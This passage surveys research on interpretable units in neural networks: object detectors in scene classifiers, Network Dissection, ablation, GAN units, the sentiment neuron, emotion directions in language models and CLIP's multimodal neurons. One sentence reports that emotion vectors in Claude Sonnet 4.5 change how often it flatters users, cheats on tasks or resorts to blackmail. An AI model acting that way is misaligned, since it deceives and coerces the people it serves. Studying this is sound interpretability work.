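One version of this test used photographs in which people had already outlined and named the objects, so the objects that remained could be counted. The bed remained in 87 per cent of bedrooms, the wall in 28 per cent and the window in 21 per cent. Bookcases remained in 96 per cent of bookstores and paintings in 81 per cent of art galleries. The scene network's answers therefore depended heavily on a few objects, but this test could not show whether any single unit responded to them.

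The team looked at the pictures that activated each unit most. Like Zeiler and Fergus, they covered parts of each picture and measured the change in activation. They used about 5,000 copies of each picture, each with a patch 11 pixels square in a different spot. They then averaged the resulting maps over a unit's top pictures to find the size of the region it typically responds to. In the last convolutional layer, this region was about 72 pixels across, although a unit there can receive input from a region 195 pixels across.

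Crowdworkers then saw the 60 pictures that activated a unit most, reduced to the regions that caused the response. They named the common theme in their own words, marked the pictures that did not fit it, and chose one of six categories for it, from simple colours to whole scenes. A unit's *precision* is the share of pictures that fit the theme. When the team compared the kinds of theme in each layer, it used only units with a precision above 75 per cent, which were about 60 per cent of the units in each layer.

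Of the 256 units in the scene network's last convolutional layer, 115 did not detect objects. Among the rest, several units often detected the same object. Fifteen responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps, and each lamp unit responded most strongly to a particular type of lamp. The object network had fewer object units than the scene network, even though it was trained on object labels. Fifteen of its units responded to dogs, which are common among ImageNet's classes.

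The researchers could not say what the 115 other units do. They suggested that training might have been incomplete, or that these units represent textures or parts.

### Why beds and not walls

A network might learn to detect the objects that appear most often in its training images, or those that best distinguish one scene from another. Nearly all indoor scenes have walls, so detecting one hardly helps to tell a bedroom from a kitchen, while a bed is almost enough to do so on its own.

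Zhou and colleagues tested whether the number of units that detect an object depends more on how common the object is or on how useful it is for identifying scenes. They used 8,220 fully annotated photographs from the same 205 scene categories. The number of units for an object had a correlation of 0.54 with how often the object appears. To measure usefulness, they calculated how well each object alone identifies each scene, then counted the scenes for which it was the most informative object. The number of units had a correlation of 0.84 with this count. Usefulness also explains why the person units in Hinton's family-tree network encoded nationality but not sex.

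The researchers were looking for something like object detectors and had reasons to expect them. Their paper argues that objects define scenes, and that objects in a room are arranged more loosely than the parts of a face, which makes them natural building blocks. It still calls the result surprising, because nobody had labelled any objects in the training photographs. In MIT News' *Object recognition for free* (May 2015), Antonio Torralba, a senior member of the team, said the network could instead have used corners or fragments of objects that make no sense to people.

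In the same article, Alexei Efros, a computer scientist at Berkeley, suggested that a powerful model trained on very limited tasks "could also be doing less limited things". In this case the network still outputs only the name of a scene, and a person can use it to locate a lamp only if they already know which unit to read.

The correlation of 0.84 comes from one trained network, and useful objects may differ from useless ones in other ways. A stronger test is to change the task and see whether the units change with it, but this requires labelling the units of many networks, which is slow and expensive with crowdworkers.

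### Scoring units automatically

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the crowdworkers with a collection of photographs called Broden, in which people had already marked 1,197 concepts, most of them pixel by pixel. The concepts include objects, parts, materials, textures, colours and scenes. The method scores each unit as follows:

1. Run every photograph through the network and record the unit's activation at each position.
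2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5 per cent of all positions.
3. Enlarge each grid of activations to the size of the photograph and mark the pixels above the threshold.
4. Compare the marked pixels with the pixels that people labelled with each concept.

The comparison uses a ratio called *intersection over union*, calculated over all the photographs together:

IoU = (pixels both marked and labelled) / (pixels marked, labelled or both)

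Suppose the photographs contain 10 million pixels. The unit marks 0.5 per cent of them, or 50,000. If lamps cover 80,000 pixels and the unit marks 20,000 of those, the IoU is 20,000 / (50,000 + 80,000 − 20,000), or about 0.18. The program labels the unit with its highest-scoring concept, and counts the unit as a detector if that score is above 0.04.

This standard is lenient. In the example, a unit reaches 0.04 when only 5,000 of its 50,000 marked pixels fall on lamps. That is over 12 times the 400 expected by chance, but the unit would miss 94 per cent of the lamp area, and nine tenths of its strongest responses would fall on other things. The highest possible score is also low for concepts that cover a large area. If sky covers a million pixels, a unit that marks 50,000 cannot score above 0.05 for it.

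Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, use two units to explain why they chose a tight activation threshold. At that threshold, the units match paintings and horses, but at looser thresholds both match "brown" best. The best units for buses and aeroplanes in newer networks scored above 0.25. Raising or lowering the 0.04 cut-off changes the number of detectors, but the ranking of the networks stays stable.

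Human raters judged that 71 per cent of the program's labels for interpretable units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer described most of the image patches that activated the unit most strongly, compared with 91 per cent of labels written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37 and 82 per cent. The method also cannot identify a unit that detects something missing from the Broden dataset, such as the corner of a room.

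### Changing the task

Automatic scores let researchers compare many training tasks. Among AlexNet networks, the one trained on 365 kinds of scene matched the most distinct concepts. Zhou and colleagues also examined 12 networks trained without human labels, on tasks such as solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs or predicting the sounds that accompany a video. These networks had many texture units but few object units. The sound network did have some units for people and cars, which fits the explanation that units form when they are useful for the task, since people and cars make noise. A network that learned to colour grey photographs had almost no colour units, since its input contained no colour.

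Retraining gives the clearest evidence that the concepts a network learns depend on both its task and its earlier training. Zhou and colleagues took a network trained on ImageNet objects and continued training it on scenes. In the last convolutional layer, 139 of the 256 units still detected the same concept. Among the rest, two dog units came to detect horses and cows, which help to identify pastures and corrals, and a unit for white dogs came to detect waterfalls. When the researchers retrained a scene network on ImageNet, several units became dog detectors. When a unit's concept changed, the new one often resembled the old one in shape, texture or colour.

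### Whether "detector" is the right word

Precision measures how many of a unit's top pictures show an object, but not how many pictures of that object the unit misses. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, measured both hits and false alarms for more than 5,000 units of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. Even the most selective units missed many pictures of their object, responded to many pictures without it, or both. The same was true of units that Network Dissection had labelled as detectors in two other designs, including networks trained on scenes. Gale and colleagues conclude that these networks do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers.

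An aeroplane unit shows how both sides can be right. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied a VGG-16 network, deeper than AlexNet, that had learned to name 365 kinds of scene. Its labels included "airfield" and "hangar" but not "aeroplane", yet one unit had an IoU of 0.09 with aeroplanes. On ImageNet photographs, which the network had never seen, a threshold on this unit's activation separated aeroplanes from other objects with a balanced accuracy of 85.6 per cent. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on aeroplanes and the accuracy on other objects, so guessing scores 50 per cent.

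But only two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are aeroplanes. If both shares are 85.6 per cent, then among 1,000 pictures, one from each class, the unit would detect about 1.7 of the two aeroplanes and wrongly flag about 144 other pictures. It carries information about aeroplanes but would be a poor detector on its own. Later layers, however, combine its output with that of hundreds of other units.

### Removing units from a scene classifier

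A unit could respond to an object without contributing to the network's answers. Earlier work had found that removing units selective for one class does no more damage to overall accuracy than removing other units. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, agreed, but showed that removing a single unit can greatly reduce accuracy on particular scenes. When they removed one unit that responds to beds from an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 per cent on youth hostels and by 15 per cent on bedrooms.

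In 2020, Bau and colleagues extended the test to groups of units in VGG-16. They ranked the 512 units in its last convolutional layer by how much removing each one reduced the network's ability to tell a given scene from all others. For ski resorts, the top four detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing these four lowered accuracy on the ski-resort test from 81.4 to 64.0 per cent. Larger removals gave these results:

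| Units left in the layer | Ski resort or not, % right (chance 50) | All 365 scenes, % right (chance 0.27) |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4 | 53.3 |
| All except the top 20 for ski resorts | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| Only the top 20 for ski resorts | 77.7 | 2.1 |

Other scenes gave similar results. Removing the top 20 units for a scene reduced accuracy on that scene to 53.0 per cent on average, while removing the other 492 instead lowered it by only 3.6 points. The team ranked the units on training photographs and measured the damage on different photographs, so the effect is not an artefact of selecting units on the test pictures.

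These experiments picked units by their effect, whether or not they matched an object. A further finding links that effect to objects, since units important to many scenes matched human concepts better than units important to one scene or none. This makes sense if objects are parts that many scenes share, as ski resorts, parks and forests share trees.

The units also helped explain some errors. When the researchers imperceptibly altered a photograph of a ski resort so that the network called it a bedroom, the units for snow, mountains, houses and trees became less active, and those for beds, heads and sofas became more active.

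### Switching objects on and off in an image generator

Scene labels might carry hidden information about objects, since people chose the categories with places like kitchens and ski resorts in mind. Bau and colleagues therefore also studied generative adversarial networks, which learn without labels. In these, a generator network turns random numbers into a picture, and a second network learns to distinguish the generator's pictures from real photographs. The generator learns to make pictures that the second network classifies as real.

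Of the 512 units in one middle layer of a generator trained on photographs of kitchens, 19 matched whole objects and 41 matched parts of objects. These units activate before the picture exists, so a unit that matches ovens helps to draw an oven instead of detecting one.

In a generator trained on photographs of churches, Bau and colleagues set to zero the 20 units that best matched trees. Across 10,000 pictures, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3 per cent. Other objects stayed as they were, and walls and windows appeared where trees had been. Bau and colleagues take this as a sign that the generator had already computed the hidden parts of the building, although later layers might instead have filled the gap once the trees were gone. Nearly half the tree area remained, so other units must also help to draw trees.

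They also set 20 door units to a high activation at chosen positions. Doors appeared readily on buildings, especially where there was already a window, and their size and style suited the building. The same intervention almost never produced doors in the sky or on trees. Later layers evidently suppress doors in implausible places, but the experiments did not show how.

*GAN Dissection* (2018), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, including Bau and Zhu, tested which objects could be removed from a generator's pictures. In pictures of conference rooms, removing 20 units erased most of the people, curtains or windows, but tables and chairs only became smaller or sparser. Windows in bedrooms were just as hard to remove. The researchers suspect that the generator cannot leave out objects that almost every example contains, and point out that building codes require bedrooms to have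 windows.

Some units produced visible flaws in the generated pictures. By looking at the pictures that activated each unit most, a person could find 20 such units among 512 in about ten minutes. Removing them, without retraining the network, improved a standard measure of the distance between generated and real pictures from 43.16 to 27.14. Removing 20 random units instead left it at 43.17.

### Object outlines from training without labels

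Training without labels can produce many object units, as it did in the networks that generated images of churches and kitchens, but the networks trained on jigsaw puzzles or colouring learned few. Researchers later found object structure in the attention of vision transformers.

A vision transformer cuts a picture into small squares and represents each as a vector. At every layer, it updates each vector with information from the others, in proportions called attention, which it calculates from the vectors. One extra vector collects information about the whole picture. Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, trained such networks with DINO, a method in which a network learns to match the output of a slowly updated copy of itself on different crops of the same picture. In the last layer, the extra vector's attention traced the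 outlines of objects.

Researchers can turn this attention into a mask by keeping the squares that receive most of it, and score the mask by intersection over union. The review *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025) reports that DINO's masks scored 45.9 per cent, compared with 27.3 per cent for a transformer trained on the same pictures with labels. These masks locate an object without identifying it, so this finding differs from the discovery of a unit that detects beds.

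Other methods besides DINO also produce these outlines. *Teaching Matters* (2022) reports masks comparable to DINO's from three other label-free methods, and much worse ones from the later layers of transformers trained with labels. *ViTAMINS* (2026) still calls it unclear whether the effect is specific to methods like DINO, but its own pictures show several methods separating foreground from background.

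Training with labels can also produce the outlines if the network has a suitable design. *Emergence of Segmentation with Minimalistic White-Box Transformers* (2023) describes CRATE, a redesigned transformer trained only to classify pictures. Its masks scored 23.9, compared with 14.1 for an ordinary transformer trained the same way.

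## The sentiment neuron in a character-level language model

Networks that read text one character at a time also learn units that people can name. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained such networks to predict the next character of Tolstoy's *War and Peace* (3.3 million characters) and of the source code of Linux, an operating system (6.2 million). Like Elman's network, theirs carry activations forward from one step to the next. They use a design called *long short-term memory* (LSTM), in which each unit has a memory cell that can hold a value for a long time. At every character, the cell's value c changes to

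c′ = f·c + i·g

Here g is new content between −1 and 1. The *gates* f and i are each between 0 and 1: f sets how much of the old value the cell keeps, and i sets how much new content it adds. When f is 1 and i is 0, the value does not change.

Karpathy and colleagues coloured each character of a text by the value of a single cell. One cell's value was high at the start of a line and fell until the line ended, which helps to predict line breaks. Other cells switched on inside quotation marks or comments, and another's value rose as code was indented more deeply.

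The researchers knew that an LSTM could track quotation marks, since a person can write the weights for such a cell by hand. They doubted that training would produce such weights, because their procedure traced the effects of a weight over only 100 characters at a time. Yet the quotation cell stayed on through a quotation of about 230 characters. They suggested that the cell developed from short quotations and then also worked on longer ones. They published pictures of a few selected cells but did not test the network with any of those cells removed, so it is unclear how much its predictions depended on any one cell.

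### One unit among 4,096

A reviewer's opinion has to be inferred from the text, unlike quotation marks and line breaks, which are visible in it. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network with a single layer of 4,096 LSTM units at OpenAI. They trained it to predict each next byte in one pass through 82 million Amazon product reviews, a total of 38 billion bytes. In English text, a byte is nearly always one character. Training took about a month on four graphics processors. By the end, the network typically gave the correct next byte a probability of about 46 per cent.

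The team then froze the network and trained a probe to judge whether a text was positive or negative from the network's 4,096 cell values after the last character. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from film reviews, the probe got 91.8 per cent right. The previous best was 90.2 per cent, from a combination of 30 models. With 232 labelled sentences, the probe matched that combination, which had been trained on all 6,920.

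The probe's training included a penalty on the size of its weights, known as an L1 penalty. It minimised

error + λ Σ |w|

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The more common penalty adds up the squares of the weights, which rewards spreading. Splitting a weight of 1 equally among 100 units cuts the sum of squares from 1 to 0.01, but it leaves the L1 sum at 1. An L1 probe therefore gains nothing by spreading its weights. It relies on the units that give the clearest signal for their weight and sets most of the others to exactly zero.

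Radford and colleagues noticed that the probe used surprisingly few units, and that one of them mattered far more than the rest. On film reviews from IMDB, the distribution of this unit's final values had two peaks, one for negative reviews and one for positive. A threshold on this unit alone classified 92.30 per cent of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88 per cent for a probe on all 4,096 units. A unit with a weight of zero may still carry information that the probe gets from other units, so these results do not establish the team's conclusion that this one unit held almost everything the network retained about sentiment.

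The unit's value also changes as the network reads. OpenAI's announcement *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) reports that words such as "best" and "horrendous" cause large shifts. In a sentence about something that "got lost in the film", the value fell after "lost" and fell further at the sentence's end, although "in the film" expresses no opinion.

### Holding the unit fixed while the network writes

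Radford and colleagues also tested whether the network uses the unit when it writes text. To generate text, a program draws a character from the network's predicted probabilities, feeds it back as the next input, and repeats. The team set the sentiment unit to +1 or −1 at every step and changed nothing else.

One review generated with the unit set to +1 began "Best hammock ever!", and another generated with it set to −1 complained of "a waste of time and money". Setting the unit did not fully control the sentiment, and one of the negative reviews opened with "Great little item". A later version of the paper, *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2018), reports that every negative sample contained negative sentences but some also contained positive ones. It suggests that this may be because the training data had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star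 reviews.

The two sets of samples clearly differ, but the evidence is thin. The team published five random samples for each setting, with no success rate and no comparison in which they fixed some other unit. *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models* (2019) describes how other researchers used the method to control the sentiment of machine-written reviews, in a study of whether people and programs can detect such reviews.

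### Longer reviews and other kinds of text

The method did less well on Yelp reviews of businesses. With the full set of 598,000 examples, it scored 95.22 per cent, slightly below the 95.64 per cent of a simple classifier that counts words and short phrases. Accuracy levelled off after about ten labelled examples, rising by little more than one percentage point as the number of examples grew ten-thousandfold.

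Radford and colleagues give several reasons. Yelp reviewers care about hospitality and location, which product reviews seldom mention. A network that works byte by byte also tends to reflect the last few sentences of a long text. A simple probe on a frozen network can learn only a limited amount from additional labels.

The network did less well on text other than reviews. In one standard test, a model scores how similar two sentences are in meaning. The sentences describe pictures and videos, as in "A sea turtle is hunting for fish". The network's scores had a correlation of 0.79 with human ratings, compared with 0.86 for an earlier network trained on books. The team thought it unrealistic to expect a network trained only on product reviews to represent such sentences precisely.

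### What OpenAI was looking for

Radford and colleagues set out to learn a representation that accurately captured sentiment without using labels, although the sentiment unit is sometimes taken for an accident. They suspected that training on novels was part of why earlier networks had judged reviews poorly, so they trained theirs on reviews. However, they chose the network's design by how well smaller versions predicted text, whereas word2vec's designers compared networks by their analogy scores.

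The training objective contained no term for sentiment, and the researchers had not tried to make a single unit represent it. OpenAI wrote that it was "very surprised" that the network had learned an interpretable feature, and that predicting the next character had led it to learn the concept of sentiment. Surprise at the interpretable feature is easier to credit, since the team had built the experiment to find out whether the network would learn sentiment. But they had written beforehand that it was unclear whether such a low-level task could support high-level representations.

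### What the other 4,095 units contain

In 2019, Donnelly and Roegiest, in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested how much a classifier needs the sentiment unit. They used the network that OpenAI had released and trained new probes on all its units, on all but the sentiment unit, and on the sentiment unit alone. They drew their own training and test sets, so their figures differ slightly from OpenAI's:

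| Units given to the probe | Stanford treebank, % right | Rotten Tomatoes, % right | Customer reviews, % right | IMDB, % right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76 | 87.52 | 91.38 | 92.28 |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87 | 86.96 | 90.72 | 91.77 |
| Only the sentiment unit | 88.52 | 84.52 | 88.33 | 91.46 |

Leaving out the unit lowered accuracy by at most 0.7 points, and on the Stanford treebank accuracy rose slightly. The unit alone did almost as well as the full set of units on the long IMDB reviews, but about three points worse on the shorter texts.

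Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 probes on the treebank, each with 100 units drawn at random. Most of these did better than the sentiment unit alone. Only about one draw in 41 would include the sentiment unit, so it cannot explain why most of the probes did better. The random groups had one advantage, since a probe with 100 weights can adapt to the data more than a single threshold can. But the result still refutes the claim that nearly all the information about sentiment was in one unit.

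Donnelly and Roegiest's result does not refute the generation test, because they removed the unit from the probe's inputs, not from the network. The unit still worked as usual while the network read each review, and it could pass its information to other units, since every unit's output helps to compute the others at the next step. A probe may therefore be able to do without the unit even if changing the unit's value changes the sentiment of the text the network generates.

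Setting the sentiment unit to +1 or −1 changed what the network wrote, regardless of how many other units also reflected sentiment. Fixing the values of some of those other units might have changed the text too, but neither team reports trying this. Testing how much the network depends on the sentiment unit would require holding it at zero while the network reads and measuring how much worse it predicts the next byte.

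Donnelly and Roegiest also found that adding words to a text could easily make the probe misclassify it. When they added "Wonderful" to the end of every test sentence from the treebank, the accuracy of the probe on all units fell from 91.8 to 52.2 per cent. Adding "Terrible" instead reduced it to 72.2 per cent. One extra word made little difference to accuracy on IMDB reviews, which are about ten times as long, but ten extra words reduced it to between 50 and 53 per cent.

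The weakness comes largely from reading the units only after the last character. Radford and colleagues described the sentiment unit as a running estimate of *local* sentiment, and a final "Wonderful" makes the end of a review positive. Averaging each unit's value over the whole text solved most of the problem, giving 89.1 per cent accuracy on the treebank with "Wonderful" added. On unaltered sentences, however, the averages scored 88.0 per cent, almost four points below the final values.

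### Why sentiment, and why in one unit

Radford and colleagues called it an open question why the network represented sentiment so neatly, but one of the possible causes they offered is that sentiment helps to predict text. Suppose that the letter "g" follows "this is " 40 per cent of the time in positive reviews and 10 per cent of the time in negative ones, and that both kinds are equally common. A network that doesn't track sentiment can at best predict "g" with a probability of 25 per cent every time. One that does can use the right probability for each review, which saves about 0.09 bits on average at that letter. This is small compared with the 1.12 bits per byte that the real network needed, but a reviewer's opinion usually lasts for many sentences, so the same remembered value helps repeatedly. Hinton's nationality unit formed for a similar reason.

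This explains why the network would learn sentiment but not why a single unit would carry it. Radford and colleagues suggest that the gates may be responsible, because each gate multiplies the value of just one cell. If ten cells stored sentiment together, the network would have to keep ten gates open for hundreds of characters instead of one. In Saxe's simplified network, which has no such operation, nothing favours single units.

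Retraining gives this idea some support. The 2018 version of the OpenAI paper describes a second network, identical except for a technical change in how it stored its weights. Its best single unit scored 92.42 per cent on IMDB, almost the same as the first network's 92.30, and such a close match would be unlikely if nothing favoured single units. Sejnowski and Rosenberg, by contrast, could not match units across retrained NETtalk networks.

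Others repeated the training from scratch. In *Large Scale Language Modeling* (2018), Puri, Kirby and colleagues at the chip maker NVIDIA used 128 processors to cut the training time from a month to about four hours. Their network scored 90.1 per cent on the treebank and 90.4 per cent on IMDB, and one with twice as many units scored 93.8 per cent on the treebank. They did not look at single units in the paper, but Donnelly and Roegiest report that both NVIDIA's network and their own retrained one had a strong sentiment unit, with the opposite sign to the original's. The sign is arbitrary, because reversing it along with the weights that depend on it leaves the predictions unchanged.

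All these networks had the same design and were trained on the same Amazon reviews. The replications therefore show that the result was not a fluke of one training run, but they cannot separate the effect of the gates from the effect of the data.

### A sentiment direction in large language models

OpenAI saw the result as a reason to train larger networks on next-step prediction, which led to its GPT models. These are transformers, which have no LSTM gates and keep a running vector for every word or piece of a word. A concept need not be represented by a single number in that vector.

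Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, name the sentiment neuron as a forerunner of their work on transformers. They gave models short texts such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it" and recorded the activations at the adjective. They then subtracted the average for 30 negative adjectives from the average for 30 positive ones to get a direction representing sentiment. Four other methods gave similar directions in the first layer of a small GPT-2 model, with cosine similarities between 0.73 and 0.99. Each direction combined many activation values, whereas the sentiment neuron was a single unit.

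A word's position along the direction also depended on its context. In "Don't doubt it", the word "doubt" was negative in the early layers and positive in later ones. Across 27 phrases with similar negations, the sign changed in 78 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on how the researchers found the direction.

Tigges and colleagues removed the sentiment direction from the running network, which Donnelly and Roegiest had not done with the sentiment unit. They tested Pythia, an open family of language models, on treebank reviews that the model had classified correctly. Removing the direction everywhere reduced accuracy from 100 to 62 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Removing random directions changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. When they removed the sentiment direction only at commas, accuracy still fell to 82 per cent. The model had evidently gathered the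 sentiment of a phrase at the comma that followed it, much as the 2017 unit's value changed sharply at the end of a sentence.

The direction could also steer what a model wrote. When the team subtracted larger and larger multiples of the direction as a model continued an enthusiastic film review, the continuations became steadily more negative but remained mostly coherent. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (2024), a revised version of the paper, reports similar results for three more families of models. The team suspects that the apparent single direction may consist of several narrower ones, and their experiments don't account for all of a model's performance.

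### From sentiment to separate emotions

Later researchers looked for units tied to particular emotions, which are finer categories than positive and negative. *Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?* (2026) traces this idea to the 2017 paper. In *Do Large Language Models Have “Emotion Neurons”?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) examined two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. They gave the models dialogues labelled with six emotions and selected the 1 per cent of units whose activity was most concentrated on particular emotions. In the smaller model, the number of selected units ranged from 1,070 for surprise to 1,882 for anger.

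Switching off these units had uneven effects. In the smaller model, switching off the disgust units cut accuracy on disgust from 96 to 37 per cent, but switching off the happiness units barely changed accuracy on happiness, and accuracy on anger rose slightly without the anger units. In the larger model, switching off the disgust units barely affected accuracy on disgust. Lee and colleagues warn that stable accuracy does not show that a model has no units for an emotion, since other units may compensate.

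The selection method may partly explain this result. *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) reports that in models that process speech, switching off the units for one emotion mainly harms recognition of that emotion, but this depends on how researchers choose the units. Measures of concentration like the one Lee and colleagues used often failed to find the units with the most specific effects.

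The link between single units and emotions also seems to depend heavily on the test material. In Llama and Google's Gemma models, Maheswaran and Desarkar (2026), in *A Unified View on Emotion Representation in Large Language Models*, found roughly 100 to 200 emotion units per layer with each dataset, but different datasets shared only about ten per layer. The emotion linked to a unit could also change with the wording of the prompt. Directions were much more stable, and those calculated from one dataset could classify emotions in another with little loss of accuracy. These results favour directions over units for emotion in language models, though the general dispute over which to use when looking for concepts also involves image networks.

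Some emotions may be concentrated in fewer units than others. In *Lost in Activations*, Singh, De Clercq and Lefever (2026) studied a multilingual model in which many units varied with joy but only a few varied sharply with sadness. This evidence is correlational, and the model was trained on emotion labels, so its emotion units, unlike the sentiment unit, were not unplanned.

The most extensive study so far is *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic. The researchers had the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. To get a vector for each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over that emotion's stories and subtracted the average across all emotions. The main direction of variation among these vectors ran from negative to positive and correlated at 0.81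 with human ratings of how pleasant the emotions are. This did not surprise the researchers, who expected even simple word vectors to show a similar pattern.

Their causal results go further than the 2017 test. They asked the model to choose between pairs of activities and used its choices to score each activity, the way chess players are rated. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. Other experiments showed that emotion vectors affect how often the model flatters users, cheats on tasks or resorts to blackmail. Like the sentiment neuron, the vectors mostly followed the current passage, and the team found no lasting internal activity that represented a character's mood.

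Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions" and state that the term does not imply that the model feels anything. Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, question whether the patterns even function like emotions. They point out that the same emotion produces variable patterns of activity in human brains, whereas Claude's vectors are consistent and distinct. Human emotions also reorganise attention, motivation and the speed of decisions, while the vectors only affect what the model writes.

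## Units in CLIP that respond to pictures and words alike

In March 2021, researchers at OpenAI described units in CLIP that respond to the same subject in photographs, in drawings and in images of its written name. The company had trained CLIP, a neural network, to match pictures with captions. The sentiment unit, by contrast, responded only to text, and the object units in scene networks responded only to pictures.

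### How CLIP learns

To train CLIP, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million pictures with accompanying text from the internet. They searched for texts that contained any of 500,000 words, phrases and names, and kept at most 20,000 pairs for each. CLIP's vision side turns a picture into a vector, and its language side turns a text into a vector of the same length. At each training step, the program takes 32,768 pairs and calculates the cosine similarity of every picture with every text, which makes over a billion combinations. The probability it gives to text j for picture i is

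p = exp(k·cos(i, j)) / Σ exp(k·cos(i, m))

where the sum runs over all the texts m in the batch. Training raises this probability for the true pairs, and does the same in the other direction, from texts to pictures. It also adjusts the number k, which sets how much small differences in similarity matter. At its starting value of about 14, a text whose cosine is 0.1 higher than another's gets about four times the probability. At the highest value the team allowed, 100, it gets about 22,000 times the probability.

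Anyone can then use CLIP as a classifier by writing a caption for each option. If a picture's vector is closer to the vector for "a photo of a dog" than to the vector for "a photo of a cat", the answer is "dog".

This objective rewards a shared response because captions often name a subject however it appears. A photograph of an actor in costume, a comic-book panel and a poster with the title in large letters may all have "Spider-Man" in their captions, so their vectors should all lie close to the vectors of texts about him. Some captions, called *parrot captions*, also reward reading directly because they repeat words visible in the picture. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) argues that they train CLIP to look for text.

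The training objective does not explain why a single unit would respond to all three pictures, because three separate units, each with the same effect on the picture's vector, would work equally well. The sentiment unit is similarly hard to explain. Memory gates might account for that unit, but CLIP's vision side has none.

### Spider-Man and other units

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) examined the last convolutional layer of the vision side in four CLIP models of different sizes, concentrating on a mid-sized model with about 2,560 units in that layer. For each unit, they compared synthetic images from feature visualization with the dataset pictures that activated it most. They also turned English words into images and recorded which ones the unit responded to. Because a single synthetic image often mixed several kinds of picture, they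 developed a version of feature visualization that used a probe to steer the image towards a theme such as faces or text.

Michael Petrov and Gabriel Goh noticed the Spider-Man unit while looking through dataset pictures. It responds to photographs of the character in costume, to comics and drawings of him, to real spiders and to an image of the word "spider". For comparison, Goh and colleagues show a face unit from GoogLeNet that responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of them or to text.

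The team sorted a selection of units into families. Some units respond to a religion, a brand, a holiday or a style of art. Dozens respond to emotions, including a happiness unit that responds to both smiles and words like "joy". The team estimated that about 4 per cent of the units respond mainly to a region of the world. These units respond to the region's place names, clothing, buildings and wildlife, and often to the right part of an unlabelled map. In a sample of 50 units, the team judged 76 per cent interpretable. Another 18 per cent responded to several unrelated things, and the team could not interpret the remaining 6 per cent.

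Most of the people and places that CLIP recognises have no unit of their own. Jennifer Aniston, for example, activates a unit for the television series "Friends". OpenAI reported that CLIP could often tell that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, and sometimes in which neighbourhood, but the team found no San Francisco unit and no combination of units with an obvious meaning, such as "California" plus "city".

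These units are less clearly unplanned than the lamp and bed units in scene networks, because many of CLIP's training texts name Spider-Man. But nobody specified that one unit should respond to a costume, a drawing and a printed word. The exact training objective may matter little, since Goh and colleagues found similar units in an earlier version of CLIP that learned to predict the words of captions.

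### What activates the Donald Trump unit

The team studied a few units across their whole range of activations. One responded to Donald Trump, the only person for whom they found a unit in every CLIP model. They collected about 650 pictures that activated this unit to different degrees, and sorted them by hand into categories without seeing the activations. Of the pictures that activated the unit more than 30 standard deviations above zero, over 90 per cent related to Trump. Pictures of associates such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon activated it more weakly.

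Some pictures pushed the unit's activation below zero, including four related to black and gay rights. Four pictures are too few to rely on, so the researchers took the top ten results of an image search for "black rights" and the top ten for "gay rights", without checking their activations first. These pictures reliably produced activations about 3 to 6 standard deviations below zero.

This sorting measures only the unit's precision. Goh and colleagues point out that pictures of Trump that barely activate the unit would be lost among the enormous number of pictures with activations near zero. To reduce this problem, they also searched for photographs of eleven public figures giving speeches and compared the unit's median response to each person. This comparison shows how the unit responds to clear photographs of Trump's face, but not how often it fails to respond to him in a crowd or a cartoon.

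Another unit shows why medium activations matter. It responds most strongly to the word "Ghana", and its highest activations come from flags, country names and other national symbols. At medium activations, which are much more common, it seems to respond mostly to people's ethnicity.

### The comparison with "Halle Berry" cells

Goh and colleagues compare CLIP's units to cells in the human brain. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (*Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, 2005) recorded from cells in eight epilepsy patients who had electrodes implanted to find the source of their seizures. One cell responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, to a drawing of her and to her written name. It also responded to her dressed as Catwoman, but not to other people in that role.

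Such cells were a small minority. Of 993 recorded units, some of them small groups of cells, 132 responded to at least one picture. Of those, 51 responded consistently to different pictures of the same person, animal, building or object, and eight responded to a person or object and also to its name. More recent recordings also suggest that most units that respond to a picture do not respond to the name. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* (Niediek, Reber and colleagues, 2026) reports 314 units that each responded to exactly one picture, of which only 86 also responded to the written name.

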